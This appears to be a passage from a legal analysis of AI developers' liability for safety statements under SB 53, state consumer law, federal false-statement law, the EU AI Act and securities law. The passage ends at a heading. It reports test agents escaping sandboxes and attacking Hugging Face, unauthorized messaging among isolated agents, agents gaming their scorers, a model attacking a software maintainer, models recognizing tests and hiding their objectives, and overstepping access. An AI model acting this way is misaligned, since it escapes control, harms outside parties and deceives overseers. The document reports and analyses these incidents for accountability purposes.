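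If the stricter reading is right, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it complied. It wrote in the same card that it monitored internal use of its models only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

The critics' stricter reading of the framework is more natural, though OpenAI's is not absurd. The safeguards column has the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which supports OpenAI's argument that each safeguard addresses a danger listed beside it. But a company that meant to require two conditions could easily have written both into the requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary, also gives the stricter reading, but qualifies it with "probably".

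OpenAI's defense also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" it in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this ability, and the card's evidence is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one set from Irregular, a security company. But US government testers saw it still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its cyberattack tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

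OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public.

### How vague wording protects a company

Under SB 53, the state could allege that OpenAI broke its own framework or that it made a misleading statement about complying with it. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a breach of the framework. But the state would first have to prove what the framework required, and OpenAI could argue that a requirement with two reasonable meanings does not bind it to the stricter one.

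The misstatement claim is even harder to prove. OpenAI's statement that it complied is true under its own reading but false under the Midas Project's. If OpenAI's reading was sincere and reasonable, the exception protects the statement even if a judge prefers the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI also disclosed its interpretation and the weakness of its tests in the system card, so anyone who read those disclosures knew what its claim of compliance meant.

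Suppose the framework had said, "We will not use a High-cybersecurity model at scale inside the company until misalignment safeguards are in place, whatever its autonomy." OpenAI could then have added the safeguards, limited internal use, or changed the rule. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework, but the company must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. OpenAI presented its note as a clarification that changed nothing. If the critics are right about the original meaning, the note weakened a safety rule, and OpenAI owed the public a revised framework and its reasons for the change.

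For almost ten months before the note, a legislator could have read the framework as a promise to add safeguards at the High level. OpenAI told readers about the narrower meaning when it released the first model for which the difference mattered. This timing does not show bad faith, since a company may well notice a drafting problem only when it first has to apply the rule. But the Midas Project was right that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release.

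SB 53 does not set standards for what a framework must promise, so developers can reduce their legal risk by drafting loosely. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) had criticized the same document more broadly four months before the complaint. In insurance, courts often deal with this problem by interpreting an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks, though its requirement that a statement be reasonable somewhat limits how loosely a company can interpret its own wording.

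### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The amended law lets the state's attorney general sue large frontier developers for making false statements or failing to file required reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

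The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines but applies to a narrower set of statements. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum for misleading answers to national authorities is lower, generally 1% or €7.5 million.

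The EU rule covers incomplete answers, including many half-truths, and a company can be fined even for an honest mistake if it was careless. But a company does not break the rule by publishing a misleading blog post unless it also gives the misleading information to regulators when they ask.

### False statements to federal officials

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, the main US law on lying to the federal government, makes it a crime for anyone to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even if they are not under oath. The Justice Department prosecutes these cases. An individual can go to prison for up to five years, and a company can usually be fined up to $500,000.

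An Anthropic executive who knowingly gave Commerce officials false test results during the June talks would have risked prosecution, as would an OpenAI executive who lied to Pentagon negotiators about the company's safety stack. The law gives Congress less protection, because it covers statements made in an authorized committee investigation or review but generally not what a lobbyist tells a senator informally about a pending bill. Officials such as Jeffrey Kessler are subject to the same law when they testify.

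Section 1001 is weakest against half-truths. In 2025 the US Supreme Court considered the case of Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician who had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. When he disputed the balance, he said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The Court held unanimously that a related law against false statements to influence bank regulators does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 likewise uses "false" and not "misleading". It also punishes concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose it.

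Suppose Larkfield told Commerce officials that its filter had blocked 1,960 attacks but did not mention the 40 it failed to block. If no rule required it to report the failures, prosecutors would have a weak case. The same statement could still violate SB 53, which bans misleading as well as false statements to any audience.

### Consumer-deception law

Federal and state consumer-deception laws are much older than AI and cover far more than catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions, without having to prove intent. For a first offense, it generally obtains an order to stop, not a fine. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, many of which allow penalties for a first offense.

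On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one in which the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive. The maximum penalty therefore depends on how a court counts violations. A misleading advertisement seen by a million users could bring a penalty of $10,000 if it counts as one violation, or $10 billion if each user counts as a separate violation.

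The statements that Florida attacks are not equally strong targets:

- OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" is close to puffery.
- Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is more specific, but many readers would take it as a boast.
- "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is the best target, because parents could rely on it and a court could compare it with what the product did.

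Florida also objects that OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT helping with farming, car repair and health without disclosing that it can be wrong. OpenAI can answer that the chat screen has long carried a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. That figure covers several companies' assistants, so ChatGPT's error rate may differ.

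Florida's allegation about safety testing is the one closest to the other disputes of 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and still told the public that its testing was adequate. It also says Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Much of this comes from press interviews with former employees, and the state will need internal records to prove it. Altman is also a defendant, so he could be personally liable for deceptive practices. Florida's separate fraud claim is against the company alone and depends on consumers having relied on the safety claims.

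Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts: Iowa, Nebraska, Kansas, Arkansas, Montana, Idaho, West Virginia and Arizona. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about the product's safety, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The lawsuits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

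OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It cited parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and asked for industry-wide rules. "Industry-leading" is puffery, but the comparison with other products is specific enough to check. The reply describes the protections available in October but does not address whether OpenAI's earlier safety statements were accurate when it made them, which is what the deception claims are about.

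These laws can also cover statements about subjects that SB 53 leaves out. When OpenAI said in February that mass surveillance "cannot happen", some customers were deciding whether to switch to Claude, so a state could argue that the assurance was partly a sales pitch. OpenAI would answer that it was speaking about public policy, which has stronger constitutional protection than advertising. In November, California used a similar law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

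### Which law covers which statement

In the table, "SB 53 subjects" means catastrophic risk, the management of that risk and, for large developers, compliance with their safety frameworks. Starting in January, New York's RAISE Act will add penalties for false statements by large developers.

| Statement | SB 53 | Consumer-deception law | Section 1001 | EU AI Act's information rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
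| Blog post | Yes, on SB 53 subjects | Yes, if it could mislead customers about the product | No, unless the company submits it to federal officials | No, unless the company uses it to answer a formal request |
| Briefing to officials | Yes, on SB 53 subjects | Usually not | Yes, for deliberate falsehoods to federal agencies; only some briefings to Congress | Yes, if it answers a formal request from the Commission |
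| System card | Yes, on SB 53 subjects | Yes, if it could mislead customers | No, unless the company submits it to federal officials | No, unless the company uses it to answer a formal request |
| Executive's social-media post | Probably, on SB 53 subjects, if the executive speaks for the company | Yes, if it promotes the product; the executive may be personally liable | Usually not | No |

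## Statements after AI agents attacked outside systems

California's lawsuit of November 16, brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly concerns OpenAI's public statements about how it tests dangerous models. Whether those statements misled anyone depends on what OpenAI knew at each point that summer, and most of the available timeline comes from OpenAI.

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to show the models' full abilities. Agents taking the test got onto the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. On July 16 Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, that it did not know which model was responsible, and that it was still checking whether the attack had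 affected customer data. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

### The July 21 announcement

On July 21, a day after linking its own models to the attack, OpenAI announced that they had carried it out. This was fast for such a damaging admission. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and called the incident unprecedented. The headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", was softer. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Altman describing "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". A company that had been the victim could have used either phrase, though the post itself was clear about whose models had attacked.

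Some of the post's details made OpenAI look better than the facts it published later. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI later said that the internal alert came on July 19, six days after the attack ended, and concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff saw the link to Hugging Face only on July 20, after they found stolen credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI's sentence was a half-truth because its team did discover something internally, but most readers would have thought it had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face.

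The post also left out that the agents had been working together. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down 311 software repositories that agents were using as a message board, so people at the company knew about the communication before the announcement. This was one of the most important facts for anyone wondering whether developers can control large groups of agents. OpenAI could have written, "Our agents were exchanging messages we had not authorized, and we don't yet know how many were involved."

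Outsiders soon asked OpenAI for more information. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on July 23, saying the company was still investigating. The next day a spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date. On July 28 OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post, and Hugging Face published a 23-page report to which, Fortune noted, OpenAI had contributed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study.

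In a bullet point in its July 28 update, OpenAI said that no models "planned for upcoming release" had helped exploit Hugging Face. It later disclosed that an internal model from the same family as its next product, Astra, had taken part in an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19. That model's later training differed from Astra's, and it was not meant for release. The July 28 statement was accurate because it covered only Hugging Face, but a customer waiting for Astra could have concluded that no closely related model had misbehaved. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the update knew that the other model had taken part in the July 19 attack.

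### The two reports of August 26

OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after the first announcement. The report contains most of the admissions that critics have since used against the company.

After an internal team saw an agent reach the internet in late May, other staff had warnings too. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, told its maker about the flaw the next day, and let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7. The activity that led agents to Hugging Face began on July 8.

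OpenAI also disclosed that on May 26 agents had used six Hugging Face users' exposed access tokens to create a repository on the platform. It said it had no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

In its July 21 post, OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated", but its staff had already found agents getting past their limits at least twice. It was fair to call breaking into another company "unprecedented", but readers had no way to know about the earlier warnings. Like Larkfield's chief executive, whoever approved the post could have asked the July 5 responders what they had found. In August OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This was a real admission, but it understated the problem, since OpenAI had restarted tests two days after finding a serious compromise.

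An outside investigation came out the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that more than 70,000 messages and files passed between about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, took no payment from the company, and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

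Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' motives differently than OpenAI did in July. OpenAI had written that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and wanted the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were trying to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents also recognized that the activity was unethical and outside the test's scope, but joined anyway. The transcripts contain deliberate cheating, not just the excessive diligence that "hyperfocused" suggests. OpenAI had labeled its July findings preliminary, so its account looks more like an early misreading than concealment.

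The investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did but very little evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew. Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from July 7 to July 13. The May incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information and suggested changes to emphasis and tone, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important beyond the redactions they marked. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

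### Incidents that others brought to light

On September 4, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

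If that is right, OpenAI's leaders probably knew about the wiki when the company published its technical report ten days earlier. The report was about Hugging Face, and OpenAI had said it was reviewing other incidents separately, so leaving out the wiki did not make the report false. But OpenAI presented the report as a source of lessons for the whole industry, and an earlier swarm of agents writing to an outside site was an obvious thing to mention.

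Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, and that it was working with dozens of regulators. OpenAI has since created a reporting framework. The lack of a standard may explain some hesitation, but OpenAI could still have published a short notice.

More cases became public through news reports. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, cites September 23 reports that OpenAI agents had tried to break into a University of New Mexico digital library and gained access to an Australian government health database.

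The table lists what is publicly known about OpenAI's knowledge and disclosures. "Gap" means there is no public evidence of what the company told officials at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | What it told the public | What it told officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team had seen agent messages and unauthorized internet access | Nothing until August | Gap |
| June 27 to July 5 | Test agents had misused, then taken control of, an internal service | Nothing until August | Gap |
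| July 17 | Someone had attacked Hugging Face; OpenAI had not linked the attack to its agents | Nothing | Gap |
| July 20–21 | Its agents were responsible and had been exchanging messages | The attack, but not the messages | Gap |
| July 28 | Agents had used exposed credentials on a few other services | A short summary that did not name the services | Gap |
| August | Agents had flooded a German wiki, according to Reuters' sources | Nothing until September 5 | Gap; by September 5 it said it was working with dozens of agencies |
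| By November 16 | It had lost control of agents over 80 times in testing, according to California | California published the figure in its complaint | The total, but few details, according to California |

Some of these gaps may be lawful, since the Hugging Face break-in reportedly triggered none of SB 53's reporting rules. OpenAI may also have briefed officials privately.

### California's claims

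In August, before California sued, 15 attorneys general from other states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the model was an internal prototype. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to regulate products or laboratories.

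The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its case largely from OpenAI's own assurances. It alleges that the company told the public that it:

- tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight
- monitored its models robustly
- used test environments strong enough to keep models from causing damage outside
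- built appropriate safeguards into every stage of development

California calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards during experiments, but this is weaker support for a deception claim because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that it had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The July 5 discovery is much stronger evidence, because any assurance of secure testing that OpenAI made after that date would be hard to defend.

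The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring. The disclosure may help show that the monitoring was weaker than OpenAI had claimed, but it does not show that OpenAI knew this when it made the claims.

California is also suing OpenAI over its conduct. According to a summary of the full complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), the state argues that developing such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair, and that the risk to anyone with an internet-connected computer is a public nuisance. The state also counts the agents' use of stolen credentials and impersonation as deceptive acts by OpenAI. If a court accepts that theory, a developer could be liable for deception that nobody at the company intended.

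The state wants a court order to fix the practices, repayment of money and profits gained through them, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. The order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty, unless the court counted far more violations.

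The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. The next table separates the allegations from what OpenAI has admitted and what the outside investigators found.

| California's allegation | OpenAI's admission | Independent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances about secure testing were misleading | Agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face; OpenAI has not admitted misleading anyone | Agents meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages |
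| OpenAI ignored or missed warnings | Some early signals could have led to an earlier response | None; OpenAI's response was out of scope |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | It told the state so, according to the complaint | None on the total |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | None; it says it engaged constructively | None |

### The 80 incidents and the subpoenas

The California Attorney General's Office, an opponent of OpenAI, writes that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without OpenAI's answer, outsiders can't tell whether "lost control" was the company's phrase or the state's, or how many of the incidents affected anyone outside the company. Some might be no more serious than an agent opening a web page it was not supposed to reach.

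In July OpenAI had described "a small number of cases" in which agents used exposed credentials on other services. That may be consistent with the figure of 80, because a loss of control need not involve credentials and OpenAI was still searching its records. But if the company already knew of dozens of escapes on July 28, the update understated the problem. A dated list of the incidents, with a sentence on the harm from each, would settle this.

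The obstruction charge is more serious in one respect, because regulators have less room than reporters to excuse an incomplete answer. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Vinyas argues that if this is true, it is hard to believe OpenAI's public posts about the importance of transparency are in good faith.

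The California Attorney General's office sued only 48 days after serving its September subpoena. Companies often negotiate the scope of such demands and hand over documents in stages, so a limited early response does not prove obstruction. But OpenAI had evidently already counted some of what California wanted to know. The letters between the lawyers would show whether the company had promised more and when.

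### OpenAI's defense

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who pointed to the company's own August report and to the outside report, which OpenAI said it had "commissioned and published". The spokesperson said the company had also notified the organizations its agents had affected, tightened protections on its research systems, and set up a process for finding and disclosing misalignment. The spokesperson also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

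The reports are a good answer to any claim that OpenAI hid the Hugging Face attack. Much of what critics know about its missed warnings comes from the technical report, which OpenAI chose to publish. The outside investigation is also a little more independent than "commissioned" suggests, because METR took no payment and the investigators' organizations published the findings themselves. But the reports cover only one incident in depth, and California is asking about all the incidents. Publishing an accurate account in August also doesn't make an inaccurate assurance from before the attack any more accurate.

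There is good evidence that the problem is common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests. The nonprofits' lawsuit names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI.

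This helps OpenAI against the claim that its testing was unusually reckless, but much less against the deception claim. If no developer can reliably contain its agents, an assurance that the test environment is secure must come with a stronger warning. To rebut the deception claim, OpenAI would have to show that the public already understood the risk when OpenAI gave its assurances, or that the assurances were more limited than California alleges.

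### Anthropic and the British test

In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

Both organizations published detailed accounts in October, about three months after the test, whereas OpenAI published its technical report about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* reports that, in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often. Yet the model often judged such an attack harmful when asked separately. This makes it hard to excuse the attacks as a misunderstanding about whether the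 target was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is blunter than AISI's "alignment failures" and much blunter than OpenAI's "hyperfocused". But Anthropic had less to lose by being blunt. A government body had run the test, held its own records and was publishing its own analysis, so a milder description would have been easy to contradict.

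The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less, but more often wrote that they were being tested. A company that advertised only the lower attack rate would be telling a half-truth, since the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized the test.

Other incidents involving Anthropic became public in October. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites reports that a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. ABC News attributed the Philadelphia account to officials.

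### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. At that point it had not found that either company broke the law.

The Commission may have trouble fitting the incidents into its rules. OpenAI signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but as The Next Web points out, a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's jurisdiction. If the Commission does have jurisdiction and sends formal requests for information, it could fine the companies for incomplete or misleading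 answers, even if they were only careless. A reply like the one California describes could then lead to a fine, whatever the Commission decided about the incidents.

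## When securities duties reach AI companies

For most of 2026 the public could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so the securities tests applied to their statements mainly by analogy. That changed for Anthropic in November. On June 1 the company had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the public, and on October 26 it published the document. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that the SEC had declared the registration effective and that the company was selling shares at $83 each. Trading began the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX owns the developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, and investors have long been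 able to buy into Google through its parent, Alphabet.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It disclosed its own confidential S-1 on June 8 but had not decided when to go public, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). It does not appear to have filed publicly since.

### Private companies

Rule 10b-5 covers any security, so a private company that lies to the people buying its shares can be liable. But private companies usually sell to institutions and wealthy individuals under exemptions from registration, and the SEC largely leaves these buyers to ask for the information they want. A large investor can demand test results and contracts before investing, while an employee, customer or legislator cannot.

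An investor in OpenAI could in principle sue over one of its blog posts. She would have to show that the post was connected with a purchase or sale of shares. She would also have to prove that she relied on it, because private shares lack the well-developed market that would let a court presume reliance.

### Filing to go public

Federal law bars a company from offering shares to the public before it publicly files a registration statement. The SEC treats publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. A confidential draft does not count as a public filing, so these limits applied to Anthropic from June until late October. Rule 135 allows a short notice of a planned offering. Anthropic (2026) used it on June 1 to announce little more than that it had submitted a draft and had not set the price or number of shares. Once the filing is public, the company can promote the shares,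 but mainly through the prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for investors.

Google ran into these limits in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public. Google added the interview to its registration statement, which made the company legally responsible for what the founders had said.

The limits do little to excuse the gaps in Anthropic's June 12 statement on Fable 5, which came 11 days after the draft. The SEC lets a company keep giving customers the factual information it normally gives them, and telling them that the model had produced exploit code was unlikely to promote the shares. If anything, Anthropic's lawyers had more reason to worry about the company's claim that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model.

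The registration statement carries the strictest liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that the SEC's rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. If Larkfield had written in its registration statement that its filter blocked every request, the company could be liable even though its chief executive had never seen the log.

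If a serious omission came to light and Anthropic's share price fell from $83 to $60, a buyer who still held her shares when she sued could claim up to $23 for each. If buyers of all 980 million shares in the offering had valid claims, the total would be about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that some or all of the fall had another cause.

### Listed companies

A listed company must publish annual and quarterly reports, and a current report within days of certain events. It must also follow Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which bars companies from telling favored investors first. If a senior official gives material information to an analyst, or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company generally has about 24 hours to publish the information.

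Suppose Larkfield's finance chief tells a pension fund on Sunday that 40 requests got through. Regulation FD then requires Larkfield to tell the public. The regulation generally does not apply if she tells a reporter or a senator's aide instead. It therefore would not have required Anthropic to publish what it told Commerce officials in June, even if Anthropic had already been a listed company.

A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident, but the company must not delay that decision unreasonably. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. If the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national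 security or public safety, the company can wait 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120 days. AT&T used this delay in 2024 before disclosing that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers.

The rule fits some AI incidents better than others, because it covers unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or information. If OpenAI had been listed in July, its agents' attack on its own research infrastructure could have qualified. If it had judged the attack material on Monday, July 20, its report would have been due that Friday. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify, since most of the endangered data belonged to someone else. A jailbreak like the one that led to the Fable 5 order probably does not qualify, because the user sends requests through an ordinary account without breaking into any system.

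### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus covers the same conflicts as its blog posts, but for readers who could sue over an omission. Reuters saw a version before it became public, and Business Standard published the Reuters report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the public version at length.

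| Subject | Blog posts | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain risk designation | The vast majority of customers are unaffected (March 5) | Possible "material revenue losses"; customers may delay or forgo purchases |
| Order on Fable 5 | A "misunderstanding" (June 12); a "constructive resolution" (June 30) | The government could take similar action again |
| Control of models | Safeguards stronger than those of any earlier deployed model (June 12) | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives |

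The two columns are consistent. The March post was about whether the designation legally applied to a customer's use of Claude, while the prospectus was about whether customers might leave anyway. But a software firm worried that its own clients would object to Claude would have learned more from the prospectus. So would a business deciding in July whether to depend on Fable 5 again. It needed to know that another order was possible, and "constructive resolution" suggested that the trouble was over.

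Anthropic also told investors more about politics. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the company did not name Trump but described a risk of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted". The warning is a milder version of what Amodei told staff in the memo he later apologized for. Legislators could have used that information seven months earlier, when they were trying to work out why the Pentagon had acted.

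Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and acknowledged that the concern existed "within our organization". It also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". Its warnings about models hiding their objectives describe something that has already happened, as the courts expected of Alphabet and Facebook. It phrased other warnings as possibilities, such as that misbehavior during internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". Whether "could" was fair depends on what Anthropic had already seen its models do internally.

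Readers disagree about how candid the risk disclosures are. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. They are judging the disclosures by different standards. Other companies' filings contain nothing like these warnings, but "could pose" is mild compared with the 10% to 25% chance Amodei has publicly given that AI destroys humanity.

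Mowshowitz also concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that only weeks before the filing, Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced models. The essay and the S-1 are consistent if he meant that the whole industry should slow down together, but Mowshowitz's reading suggests that the essay should not be taken as a forecast of what Anthropic would do by itself.

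Few people will read the full risk section of Anthropic's offering documents. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words in the section, against 15,600 in Meta's offering documents. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours. That volume is close to the "avalanche" of information the Supreme Court worried about in *TSC*.

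### BP and Boeing

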